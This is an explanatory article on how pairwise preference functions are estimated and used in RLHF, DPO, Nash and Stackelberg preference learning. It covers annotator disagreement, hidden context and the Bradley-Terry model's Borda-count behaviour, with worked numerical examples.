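# Pairwise preference functions in language model alignment when tasks are open-ended or under-specified

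## What a pairwise preference function is and which methods depend on it

A pairwise preference function takes a request and two possible answers, and gives the probability that people prefer the first answer to the second. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these functions in the later stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, which leaves it able to imitate both good and bad writing. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should be able to describe the misconception, but it shouldn't repeat it as fact in half of its answers on the subject.

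Alignment usually means steering a model toward the behavior people want. Experts can write good answers for the model to imitate, but this is slow and expensive. Developers can also show people two answers and ask which is better, and Rafailov and colleagues note that such relative judgments are often easier to collect.

Some notation is needed. A prompt, x, is the text a user sends, and an answer, y, is the text that comes back. A policy, π, is a language model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability, π(y | x). The preference function is p(y ≻ y' | x), the probability that y wins a comparison with y' when the prompt is x. One of the two has to win, so

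p(y ≻ y' | x) + p(y' ≻ y | x) = 1,

and an answer set against an exact copy of itself gets 1/2. The notation extends to whole policies: draw one answer from π, another from π', and average p over many such draws. Suppose π gives a good answer 80% of the time and a weak one otherwise, π' always gives the weak one, and good beats weak with probability 0.9. Then π beats π' with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

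### Votes, trained models and AI judges

Developers can't observe p, so they estimate it, most directly by counting human votes. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers. If 15 of 25 people choose the first answer, the estimate is 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.1, so it is hard to tell from an even split. Most datasets have far fewer votes per pair, and nearly all possible pairs have none. For one baseline, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) sets p to the observed share of wins and uses 1/2 for every pair that nobody compared. This default reflects missing data and, unlike a 1/2 estimated from a thousand votes, is not evidence that people are evenly split.

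A trained preference model fills the gaps by learning from a finite set of comparisons to predict the winner of new ones. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, show that with unlimited data and a flexible enough neural network, the prediction equals the share of the population that prefers y. Real data are limited, however. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained five small preference models on about 10,000 comparisons each. The models turn each answer into a list of 16 numbers and combine the two lists so that swapping the answers flips the sign of the result, which ensures that the two answers' probabilities of winning sum to 1. On new prompts, each model's predictions matched the preferences of its label source about 75% of the time.

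Formenti and colleagues used an AI judge, a language model that compares answers in place of people. They asked it for a verdict on the same pair 11 times, shuffling the order of the answers each time, and averaged the verdicts to get a probability. Munos and colleagues propose starting from an AI judge and refining it on human comparisons. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) estimates p from 11,826 human-annotated dialogues in its smaller experiments and uses a ready-made critic model in the larger one.

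### Two readings of the number

Munos and colleagues interpret p = 0.7 as a 70% chance that a randomly chosen human prefers y. Formenti and colleagues accept this as a description, but argue in a footnote that p should instead be a single decision maker's degree of belief that they prefer y.

If 0.7 is the share of a population that prefers y, further polling only makes the estimate more precise. If it is a decision maker's belief that y is better, it may move close to 0 or 1 after that person checks a fact or thinks a little longer. A decision maker can also treat votes as evidence without copying them. Someone who learns that 70% of annotators (the people who do the comparing) chose a confident but false answer can still be almost certain that the other answer is better. This is a reason to use beliefs as the training target, but doing so requires specifying who the decision maker is, and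 the votes in ordinary datasets come from many different people.

The share reading is also ambiguous. A 70% share can arise because seven people in ten firmly prefer y and three firmly prefer y', or because everyone wavers and picks y seven times out of ten. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) gives a way to separate the two cases. Two different annotators, drawn at random, disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 in both cases. But if one annotator answers the same question twice, the answers never differ in the first case and differ 42% of the time in the second. The gap between the disagreement rate across annotators and the rate within one annotator measures how much of the disagreement is stable. The rate within one annotator can't be measured from a dataset in which each annotator sees each pair only once.

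### The Bradley-Terry model

Many methods do not estimate p pair by pair. They give each answer a single score, r(x, y), and derive every preference from differences between scores. The standard formula comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952:

p(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that the first beats the second. Chess ratings work in much the same way. If answers A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, then A beats B with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73, B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88. Adding 100 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the differences.

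Using one score per response keeps the formula simple but limits the preferences it can represent. If the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats C are both 0.73, the probability that A beats C has to be 0.88, whatever people actually think of A and C. No set of scores can produce a preference cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

A reward model is a network that supplies these scores. Developers fit it to comparisons by minimizing the average of

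−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the answer that won and y_l the one that lost. If the winner scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores apart in the right direction.

### Where RLHF, DPO and NLHF use comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the oldest of the three methods. In the version that Rafailov and colleagues describe, developers first fine-tune a model on good examples, then sample pairs of answers from it, have people compare them, and fit a reward model to the results. After that they train the policy by trial and error to

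maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the answers the policy produces. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. The reference policy, π_ref, is usually the model as it stood before this stage. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favors answers that the reference rarely gives. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it was fitted on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

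The objective has an exact solution, in which π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). If two answers are equally likely under the reference and their scores differ by 1, the trained policy with β = 1 gives the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, which happens to match the vote. With β = 0.1, it gives that answer more than 99.99% of the time. The same modest majority can therefore produce a mixed policy or a nearly deterministic one, depending on β, which annotators do not choose.

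In RLHF, then, comparisons enter once, when developers fit the reward model. From that point on the scores stand in for people.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around to express the score through the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

Z(x) is a normalizing constant that nobody can compute in practice, because it sums over all possible answers. But it depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. Putting what remains into the loss for reward models gives the DPO loss, again averaged over comparisons:

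−log σ(β · log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))).

At the start the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the winning answer's probability, measured relative to the reference, increases compared with the losing answer's. Pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order get more weight. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without generating new answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL constraint remains implicitly through π_ref. DPO also keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it still assumes a particular kind of preference function even though it doesn't use a reward model.

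Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) drops the scores and works with p itself. Munos and colleagues set up a game between two policies:

maximize over π, minimize over π': p(π ≻ π') − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the probability that π's answer beats that of its opponent π'. The other two are KL penalties with weight τ, one for each player. The opponent's penalty has a plus sign because the opponent minimizes the objective. Without the penalties, the solution is a policy that no other policy beats on average. During training, the current policy generates one answer, an alternative policy generates another, and the preference model's p(y ≻ y' | x), minus 1/2, serves as the reward. Because every step uses newly generated answers, NLHF needs a preference function that works on pairs no person has seen.

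In Stackelberg learning from human feedback (SLHF), proposed by Pásztor and colleagues, one policy answers the prompt first. A second policy receives the prompt and that answer, and learns to produce an answer that is preferred to the first under p. Newer proposals, such as *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026), also build on pairwise human preferences.

### Well-specified and representative

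Pásztor and colleagues write that a key limitation of SLHF is its "reliance on a well-specified and representative pairwise preference function". They add that NLHF shares this limitation and that such a function can be hard to obtain in open-ended or under-specified domains. The problem also affects RLHF and DPO, which need comparisons of the same quality and further assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

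A preference function is well-specified if the question and its context are clear and the function's mathematical form can express the true preferences. Separately, the comparisons it is based on are representative if the judges, prompts and answers match those in the finished model's intended use.

A function can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose a company asks twenty tax accountants which of two explanations of a tax rule they find easier to follow. The question is clear, and a difference in scores can represent their votes. But if the company then offers the model to people filing their first return, it has measured the preferences of the wrong readers. Even with the right readers, comparisons between 100-word explanations reveal little about the 800-word ones that the policy may write after training.

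Even when annotators, prompts and answers are a representative sample of the product's real traffic, the overall preference can be misleading. Suppose the prompt is "improve this paragraph" and 60% of annotators imagine a journal article, while the other 40% imagine a children's book. If 90% of the first group and 10% of the second choose the more formal version, its overall share is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. That figure is accurate for the population, but it describes a mild preference for formality that neither group has. A representative sample also doesn't guarantee that the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. If people prefer A to B and B to C 73% of the time, but A to C only 60% of the time, Bradley-Terry scores cannot fit all three numbers.

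Users' preferences differ even when the sample is perfect. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) observe in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that RLHF and DPO assume a single preference model, even though developers deploy the resulting models to people with diverse preferences.

### Open-ended and under-specified prompts

The limitation covers two kinds of domain, open-ended and under-specified, which cause different problems for a pairwise preference function. An open-ended prompt has many good answers and no agreed test for the best one. For example, "Write a metaphor about time", from the collection of Jiang and colleagues, is a clear request, but readers who understand it may still disagree over whether comparing time to a river is better than comparing it to a thief. Such prompts are common. Jiang and colleagues had a language model sort short English queries from real chatbot conversations,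 and it classed 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed. They also had ambiguous queries reworded for clarity, so their collection is a fairly clean sample of prompts that are open-ended but not vague.

An under-specified prompt leaves out something a judge needs to know. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a dataset of human comparisons, the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer describes the server in the first person, as robust and scalable. The other prints the command line that a user would see and waits for input. Both are reasonable responses to different interpretations of the prompt.

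A prompt can be under-specified, open-ended, or both. "Convert 50 degrees" is under-specified but hardly open-ended, since the answer is 10 Celsius if the user meant Fahrenheit and 122 Fahrenheit if they meant Celsius. A request for a refried beans recipe in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", another prompt from Zhang and colleagues, is open-ended but clear enough, and choosing between two attempts is largely a matter of taste. "Write a toast for Sam" is both, because the toast could be for a wedding or a retirement, and many different toasts would suit either occasion.

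For the metaphor, a 50% vote may accurately describe taste, and the difficulty is mostly whether the judges and metaphors sampled are representative. For the database prompt, 50% may mean that half the judges imagined one task and half the other, because the question was under-specified. One more sentence from the user would settle which task was meant, but no clarification would reveal the best metaphor. The value of p alone does not distinguish these two situations.

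A mathematics problem with a checkable answer avoids most of this. The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 is 5,050, so if one answer gives 5,050 and the other 5,000, a short program can pick the correct one. The criterion is fixed before anyone looks at the answers, and the result doesn't depend on who the users are, so there is no need to sample a population. Preferences matter only in marginal cases, such as when two correct solutions differ in clarity.

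The two kinds of standard can also rank the same policies differently, as they did in the larger experiment by Pásztor and colleagues. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers, their second policy won 44.6% of comparisons after a correction for length, and their first policy won 35.0%. On IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer follows instructions such as a word limit, the first policy did better, scoring 71.7% against 61.9% for the second. Pásztor and colleagues suspect that the second policy's longer input makes it worse at following instructions, and they propose combining comparisons with checkable rewards.

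## Why people disagree when they compare open-ended answers

Developers rely on annotators to compare open-ended answers when no program can check them, and annotators often disagree. Some of this disagreement comes from differences in taste, which a preference function should capture. But annotators also disagree because they read tasks differently, overlook mistakes, or pick a winner when they see little difference between the answers, and the labels don't distinguish these causes from taste.

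### From the prompt to the label

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked annotators' reading by blurring the text on the screen, so that people had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. For each of 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, they asked three of their 300 recruits to choose the more helpful one.

In one comparison, the user wants interesting flavorings to mix into beef patties. The first answer mentions mayonnaise and mustard, adds the odd claim that mayonnaise serves as a weapon, and offers more recipes. The second asks whether the user wants something like a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. One annotator spent a long time on the odd claim and still chose the first answer. An ordinary training set would contain only the prompt, the two answers and the winner.

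An annotator who did not write the prompt may have to guess whether "interesting" means tasty or surprising. Annotators also have to interpret the instruction for comparing answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. An annotator who reads the word the same way every time will look reliable, so repeating the question can't reveal the difference in interpretation.

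Annotators also have to reduce several qualities to one choice, so two people who score each quality the same can still choose different answers if they weight the qualities differently. Suppose both give answer A 8 out of 10 for detail and 4 for accuracy, and answer B 5 for detail and 8 for accuracy. If the first person puts 70% of the weight on detail and the rest on accuracy, A wins by 6.8 to 5.9. If the second puts only 30% on detail, B wins by 7.1 to 5.2.

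Annotators can miss errors because they don't read everything. In de Langis and colleagues' mouse-tracking experiment, annotators disproportionately skipped the later parts of answers. They reread the prompt in 26% of trials, the rejected answer in 25%, and the chosen answer in 38%. Rereading was associated with higher agreement between annotators, while long reading times and frequent movement between the texts were associated with lower agreement. The second pattern may be due more to the pairs than to the readers, since people have a reason to keep looking when the choice is close.

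Annotators who have no preference must still choose an answer if there is no tie button, and when there is one, they differ in how readily they use it. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that experts making aesthetic comparisons had individual tie rates from 0% to 25.7%. Those with higher tie rates tended to agree less with the group, which the paper interprets as a sign that too many ties hide real differences in quality. Annotators also used a 1-to-5 scale differently, with extreme scores making up 10% of some annotators' ratings and as much as 81% of others'. Rankings from these scores matched the group's less closely than rankings from pairwise choices did.

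### How often annotators disagree, and about what

Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement in two datasets whose prompts come mostly from real users. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, picking a winner or a tie and marking any preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap between two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

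In about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators disagreed on the winner and at least one had more than a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. Agreement was also low on weighted kappa, which penalizes larger disagreements more and is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

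Agreement rates look better or worse depending on the baseline. For *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators each chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39% of comparisons, two agreed on 53%, and all three chose different labels on 8%. *SocialArena* describes this as a high level of consistency, because random guessing would produce full agreement only 6% of the time. Still, at least one annotator disagreed with the others on 61% of comparisons.

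If four annotators share a preference but each makes a random error 10% of the time, they will be unanimous on only about 66% of pairs, so a high rate of contested pairs doesn't prove that people have different tastes. Leaving out pairs with only slight preferences removes some of these accidental disagreements, but not all. Zhang and colleagues read some of the remaining contested pairs and sorted them by cause. They developed ten categories on 100 pairs from each dataset, and three of them then labeled 50 new pairs from each. A pair can have several causes, so the category percentages add up to about 160%.

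| Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
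| Safety | Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Refusals because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether a mistake is there and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. The table supports this, with two reservations. The researchers inferred people's reasons from the texts, and they agreed only moderately among themselves about the causes (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Errors also played a part in about a quarter of the contested HelpSteer2 pairs, where one annotator may have noticed something another missed.

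More careful annotators would not have settled the fifth or so of contested pairs that involved an under-specified prompt.

### Twenty-five votes on the same pair

Four votes give only a rough idea of how opinion divides. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 votes per pair, which give a more detailed picture. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, has 12,500 of these votes, on 10 pairs of answers to each of 50 open-ended prompts. It also has 18,750 ratings of single answers.

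The Shannon entropy of each set of 25 votes, −Σ q log q, measures how evenly the votes were spread, where q is the share of annotators who chose each option. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 if everyone chooses the same option, 1 if votes divide evenly between two options, and 2 if they divide evenly among four. Most pairs had relatively high entropy, and on some of them every option had nearly equal support. But annotators could mark a preference as strong or weak, so entropy can also rise when they agree on which response is better and differ only on how much better it is.

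Jiang and colleagues compared human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges. All three kinds of score matched the ratings less well when two answers were similar in quality, and when annotators disagreed. Part of this drop is statistical, because random variation makes up more of the remaining differences among answers that people rate almost equally, which lowers any correlation. The result shows that these scores predict human ratings poorly when answers are close in quality, but it doesn't show how much better a perfect predictor would do.

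Close calls may be common because language models give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per prompt from each model and converted them to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A similarity near 1 means that two embeddings are almost the same. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page word for word.

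Jiang and colleagues suggest that this similarity may come from shared training data or contamination by text from other models, but they leave a causal analysis to future work.

The figures also overstate how alike the ideas are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But the original study has no human answers to the same prompts, so it can't show that models are more uniform than people.

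In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate the similarity of 90 Infinity-Chat pairs. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with their ratings of meaning, but only 0.14 with their ratings of form. The form ratings depended heavily on lists and length. Annotators gave one pair with an embedding similarity of 0.85 a similarity rating of 2 out of 5. In a separate comparison of 18 models, Qiu and colleagues found that models say similar things in different words. If so, annotators comparing two models often have little to go on except length, format and phrasing. Verbosity and format are two of the most common causes of disagreement in the table above.

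### How many votes a close call needs

A formula from Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the number of votes needed to tell a preference from a tie:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²,

where δ is the distance between the true share and 50%. It assumes independent votes and ignores ties. It allows a 5% chance of reporting a preference that doesn't exist and a 10% chance of missing one that does.

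If 60% of people prefer answer A, δ is 0.10 and the formula gives 263 votes. If 52% prefer it, δ is one-fifth as large (0.02) and 25 times as many votes are needed (6,575).

Telling a 52% preference from a 60% preference is easier than telling it from a tie, because the two shares are further apart. With the same error rates, the standard calculation for testing whether a pair's true share is 60% and not 52% is

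n ≈ (1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48) + 1.28 × √(0.60 × 0.40))² / 0.08² ≈ 400.

If a researcher instead polls two pairs separately and wants to show that their shares differ, each pair needs about 800 votes.

Few datasets have close to this many votes per pair. Even with the 25 votes per pair in Infinity-Chat, a preference can be reliably detected only if about 82% or more of people share it. Four annotators, the number used in MultiPref, will vote unanimously one time in eight when the population is evenly divided. When 60% of people prefer A, a majority of five randomly chosen annotators will pick B about 32% of the time.

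Lee applied the formula to comparisons between whole models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes each, six had margins of 10 percentage points or less, and the median margin among those six implied a need for about 500 votes. Lee recommends curated prompts when budgets are small, because preferences varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions. The evidence for this advice is mixed, since the median margin on MT-Bench was 28.5 points, slightly smaller than the 32.1 points on Chatbot Arena.

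A reward model needs far fewer votes per pair because it pools evidence from many pairs. If people slightly prefer shorter answers, that preference will show up across thousands of comparisons with one vote each. But pooling only helps with differences that recur across pairs, and what makes one metaphor better than another may not recur.

### Asking the same person twice

Collecting more votes averages out random error, but it doesn't help when people have no preference. Asking the same people again can show whether they have one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, so they were in a good position to know what they had wanted. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same answer 68% of the time, with rates of 74% when they had first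 called it much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

Someone who picks their favorite with probability 0.8 each time would match their own earlier choice 68% of the time, the same rate as the participants. Two such people with identical tastes would disagree 32% of the time. But the sample is small, and 17 matches out of 29 for slight preferences is hard to distinguish from chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some mismatches may be changes to a tie rather than full reversals.

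A single person's ratings can also be unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot answers, for pairs of near-identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues explain such cases with two older ideas from survey research and psychology. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes because there is no stable opinion behind them. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one, from whatever comes to mind. In experiments, people have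 chosen A over B but rated B higher, and they have chosen differently when the same odds were described as 90% survival rather than 10% mortality.

A PRISM annotator gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points one time and 54 another. The annotator may have judged it by a different standard each time, since the answer seems balanced to a reader who is thinking about fairness and evasive to one who wants an opinion.

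In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty participants compared chatbot answers and then explained each choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details of the answer they had rejected. This fits the idea of constructed preferences but doesn't show that the first choices were arbitrary. The explanation page showed only one answer, so participants had to catch the swap from memory, and some gave reasons that fit their original choice.

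Inconsistent choices can still be useful. If someone picks A in 75% of situations, a preference function can represent that as a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences. They object to votes that reflect no preference, and to votes that depend on things a model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the answers. They grant that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They report that the instability persists among annotators who pass attention checks, which is evidence against carelessness as the explanation.

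### Disagreement as information

Some researchers object to treating split votes as a defect. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes the word "variation" instead of "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right, even though several labels are sometimes correct.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that how researchers should treat disagreement between labelers depends on the task. The number of times a name appears in a document has one correct value, so a dissenting label is noise, and researchers should correct it. By contrast, people judge whether a text is sexist from their own experience and beliefs, so the spread of labels is part of what researchers want to measure. Pushing for agreement can make such a measurement worse. They retell the story of a study of television violence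 whose coders reached high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll don't recommend keeping every label, since people make careless mistakes on subjective tasks too.

By this standard, a dataset should keep split votes about which of two metaphors is better, but not split votes about the answer to a sum. Developers commonly ignore this distinction. They often train on only the majority's choice, and the original public version of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement.

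Zhang and colleagues tested how standard reward models score contested pairs. They trained models on each dataset, using either combined labels or every annotator's label, and evaluated them on 500 held-out examples from each dataset. Ideally, a model would give two answers similar scores when people are divided. In a model trained to predict combined HelpSteer2 scores, the two answers' scores differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner. They still differed by 1.22 points on contested pairs, and by 1.34 on those where both answers had significant support.

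For several reward models, a small gap between two responses' reward scores did not signal that annotators disagreed about them. The test measured the probability that a contested pair has a smaller gap than an uncontested one, where 50% is chance. Bradley-Terry models trained on every annotator's label scored 44% on MultiPref and 49% on HelpSteer2. Two larger public reward models scored 40% and 49% on MultiPref, while models that output a distribution of scores did better than chance.

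One reason may be that a small gap between two answers' scores can mean either that people find the answers equally good or that they are sharply divided. A single score per answer can't distinguish these cases. In the HelpSteer2 test, pairs that most annotators had called a tie had the smallest gaps, averaging 0.86 points.

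## Context that the comparison does not record

A reward model learns from the prompt, the two answers and the winner. Annotators also know how they interpreted the prompt, which instructions they received and what they like. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but doesn't reach the preference model. They argue that such context is almost always present and work out what the fitted scores measure when it is.

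In their framework, an answer a has a utility u(a, z), where z stands for the hidden context and the answer's prompt counts as part of a. In any one comparison, z has a definite value, and the annotator picks the answer with the higher utility, or either one at random if the two are equal. The learner never sees z, so it can only estimate an average over all its values:

p(a ≻ b) = P(u(a, z) > u(b, z)) + ½ · P(u(a, z) = u(b, z)).

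Many causes of disagreement fit this form. If a user asks for help with a paragraph and doesn't say who will read it, z is the intended readership. If a developer pools the votes of many people, z is the identity of the annotator. z can also be the labeling instruction. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others, and a model trained on both parts isn't given the instruction the annotator followed. When annotators misjudge the value of each answer, z is their random error.

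### Why Bradley-Terry scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry scores fitted to comparisons that omit context rank answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model that can give each answer any score, and a dataset that covers all pairs of answers equally often.

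The proof uses a property of the best fit. If an answer won more often than its score predicts, raising the score would improve the fit. At the optimum, therefore, predicted and actual wins must balance for every answer a:

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a ≻ b),

where both sums run over all the other answers. Now add 1/2 to each side, for a comparison of a with itself. The left side becomes a function of r(a) that is the same for every answer and rises as r(a) rises. An answer with more wins on the right must therefore have a higher score on the left.

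The Borda count can differ from both majority preference and average utility, as in this example from the same paper. The first three rows give each answer's utility to three groups of annotators.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of annotators | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of annotators | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of annotators | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

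A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, and its average utility is more than twice that of B. But B wins 90% of its comparisons with C, which raises its Borda count to 0.65, so a reward model would score B highest.

This result depends on which pairs people compare. If nobody compared B with C, the fitted scores would put A first. Developers usually compare answers that a model generated, not a uniform sample of all possible answers, so in practice the scores may not follow the full Borda count.

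A Borda count also leaves out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the count equals an answer's percentile among all the answers, averaged over contexts. The 60% group ranks A first of the three whether A's utility to them is 10 or 4, so A's Borda count is the same in both cases. But at 4, A's average utility would be 2.4, which is lower than B's.

When hidden context adds independent random error with the same distribution to every answer, Bradley-Terry scores and average utilities generally give the same order. Occasional slips roughly fit this description, but a false claim that fools most annotators does not, because it raises the answer's apparent value in nearly every comparison. Collecting more data won't correct that error.

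### The Pell Grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' comparisons. Most of the customers have high incomes and prefer answers about things other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

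Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users lose 0.1 in utility from seeing the grant information, because it takes up space, and 20% gain 1. An answer that includes it gets only 20% of the votes against one that omits it, but raises average utility by 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12. With only these two answers, its Bradley-Terry score is lower by log 4, or about 1.39. If the reference policy gives both equally often, RLHF with β = 0.1 keeps the information in only about one answer in a million.

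More votes would not reveal the problem. If the majority lost 0.3 instead of 0.1, the votes would be the same, but the information would lower average utility by 0.04. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that learns only from comparisons, however many, can always recover the order of average utilities.

The votes in this example could come from a perfectly representative sample of users, so better sampling wouldn't help. Ratings would help in principle, since a least-squares fit to people's true utilities recovers the average. But people use rating scales differently, and adding one person's gain to another's loss requires a common unit. The paper also warns that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Knowing each user's income would avoid most of these difficulties. A chatbot that mentioned the grant only to low-income students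 would raise average utility by 0.2 without making anyone worse off.

In the Pell Grant example the majority's preference wins, but pooling votes can also produce a compromise that suits nobody. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) simulates two annotators who compare coffees at different temperatures, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes it hot. A model fitted to their comparisons, with no record of who made which, learned to serve lukewarm coffee.

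The same happened with text. One simulated annotator favored sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the other favored sentences of 30 to 50. The trained model wrote many sentences of medium length. When a single simulated annotator favored both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both. The training method could therefore learn two preferred lengths, and failed only when it pooled the votes of two annotators who each preferred a different one.

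### Why annotators might misreport

Under the Borda count, voters can sometimes get a better result by lying about their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who want to influence a reward model have the same incentive. In the table above, B comes first, which gives the 60% group a utility of 3. If one in five members of that group falsely chose C over B, B would win only 78% of its comparisons with C, and its Borda count would fall to 0.59. A would then come first with 0.60, and the group's utility would rise to 10.

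Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, find the same weakness in two methods designed for annotators with diverse preferences. For one of the methods, they prove that a single dishonest annotator can, in the worst case, make the policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that matters to nobody.

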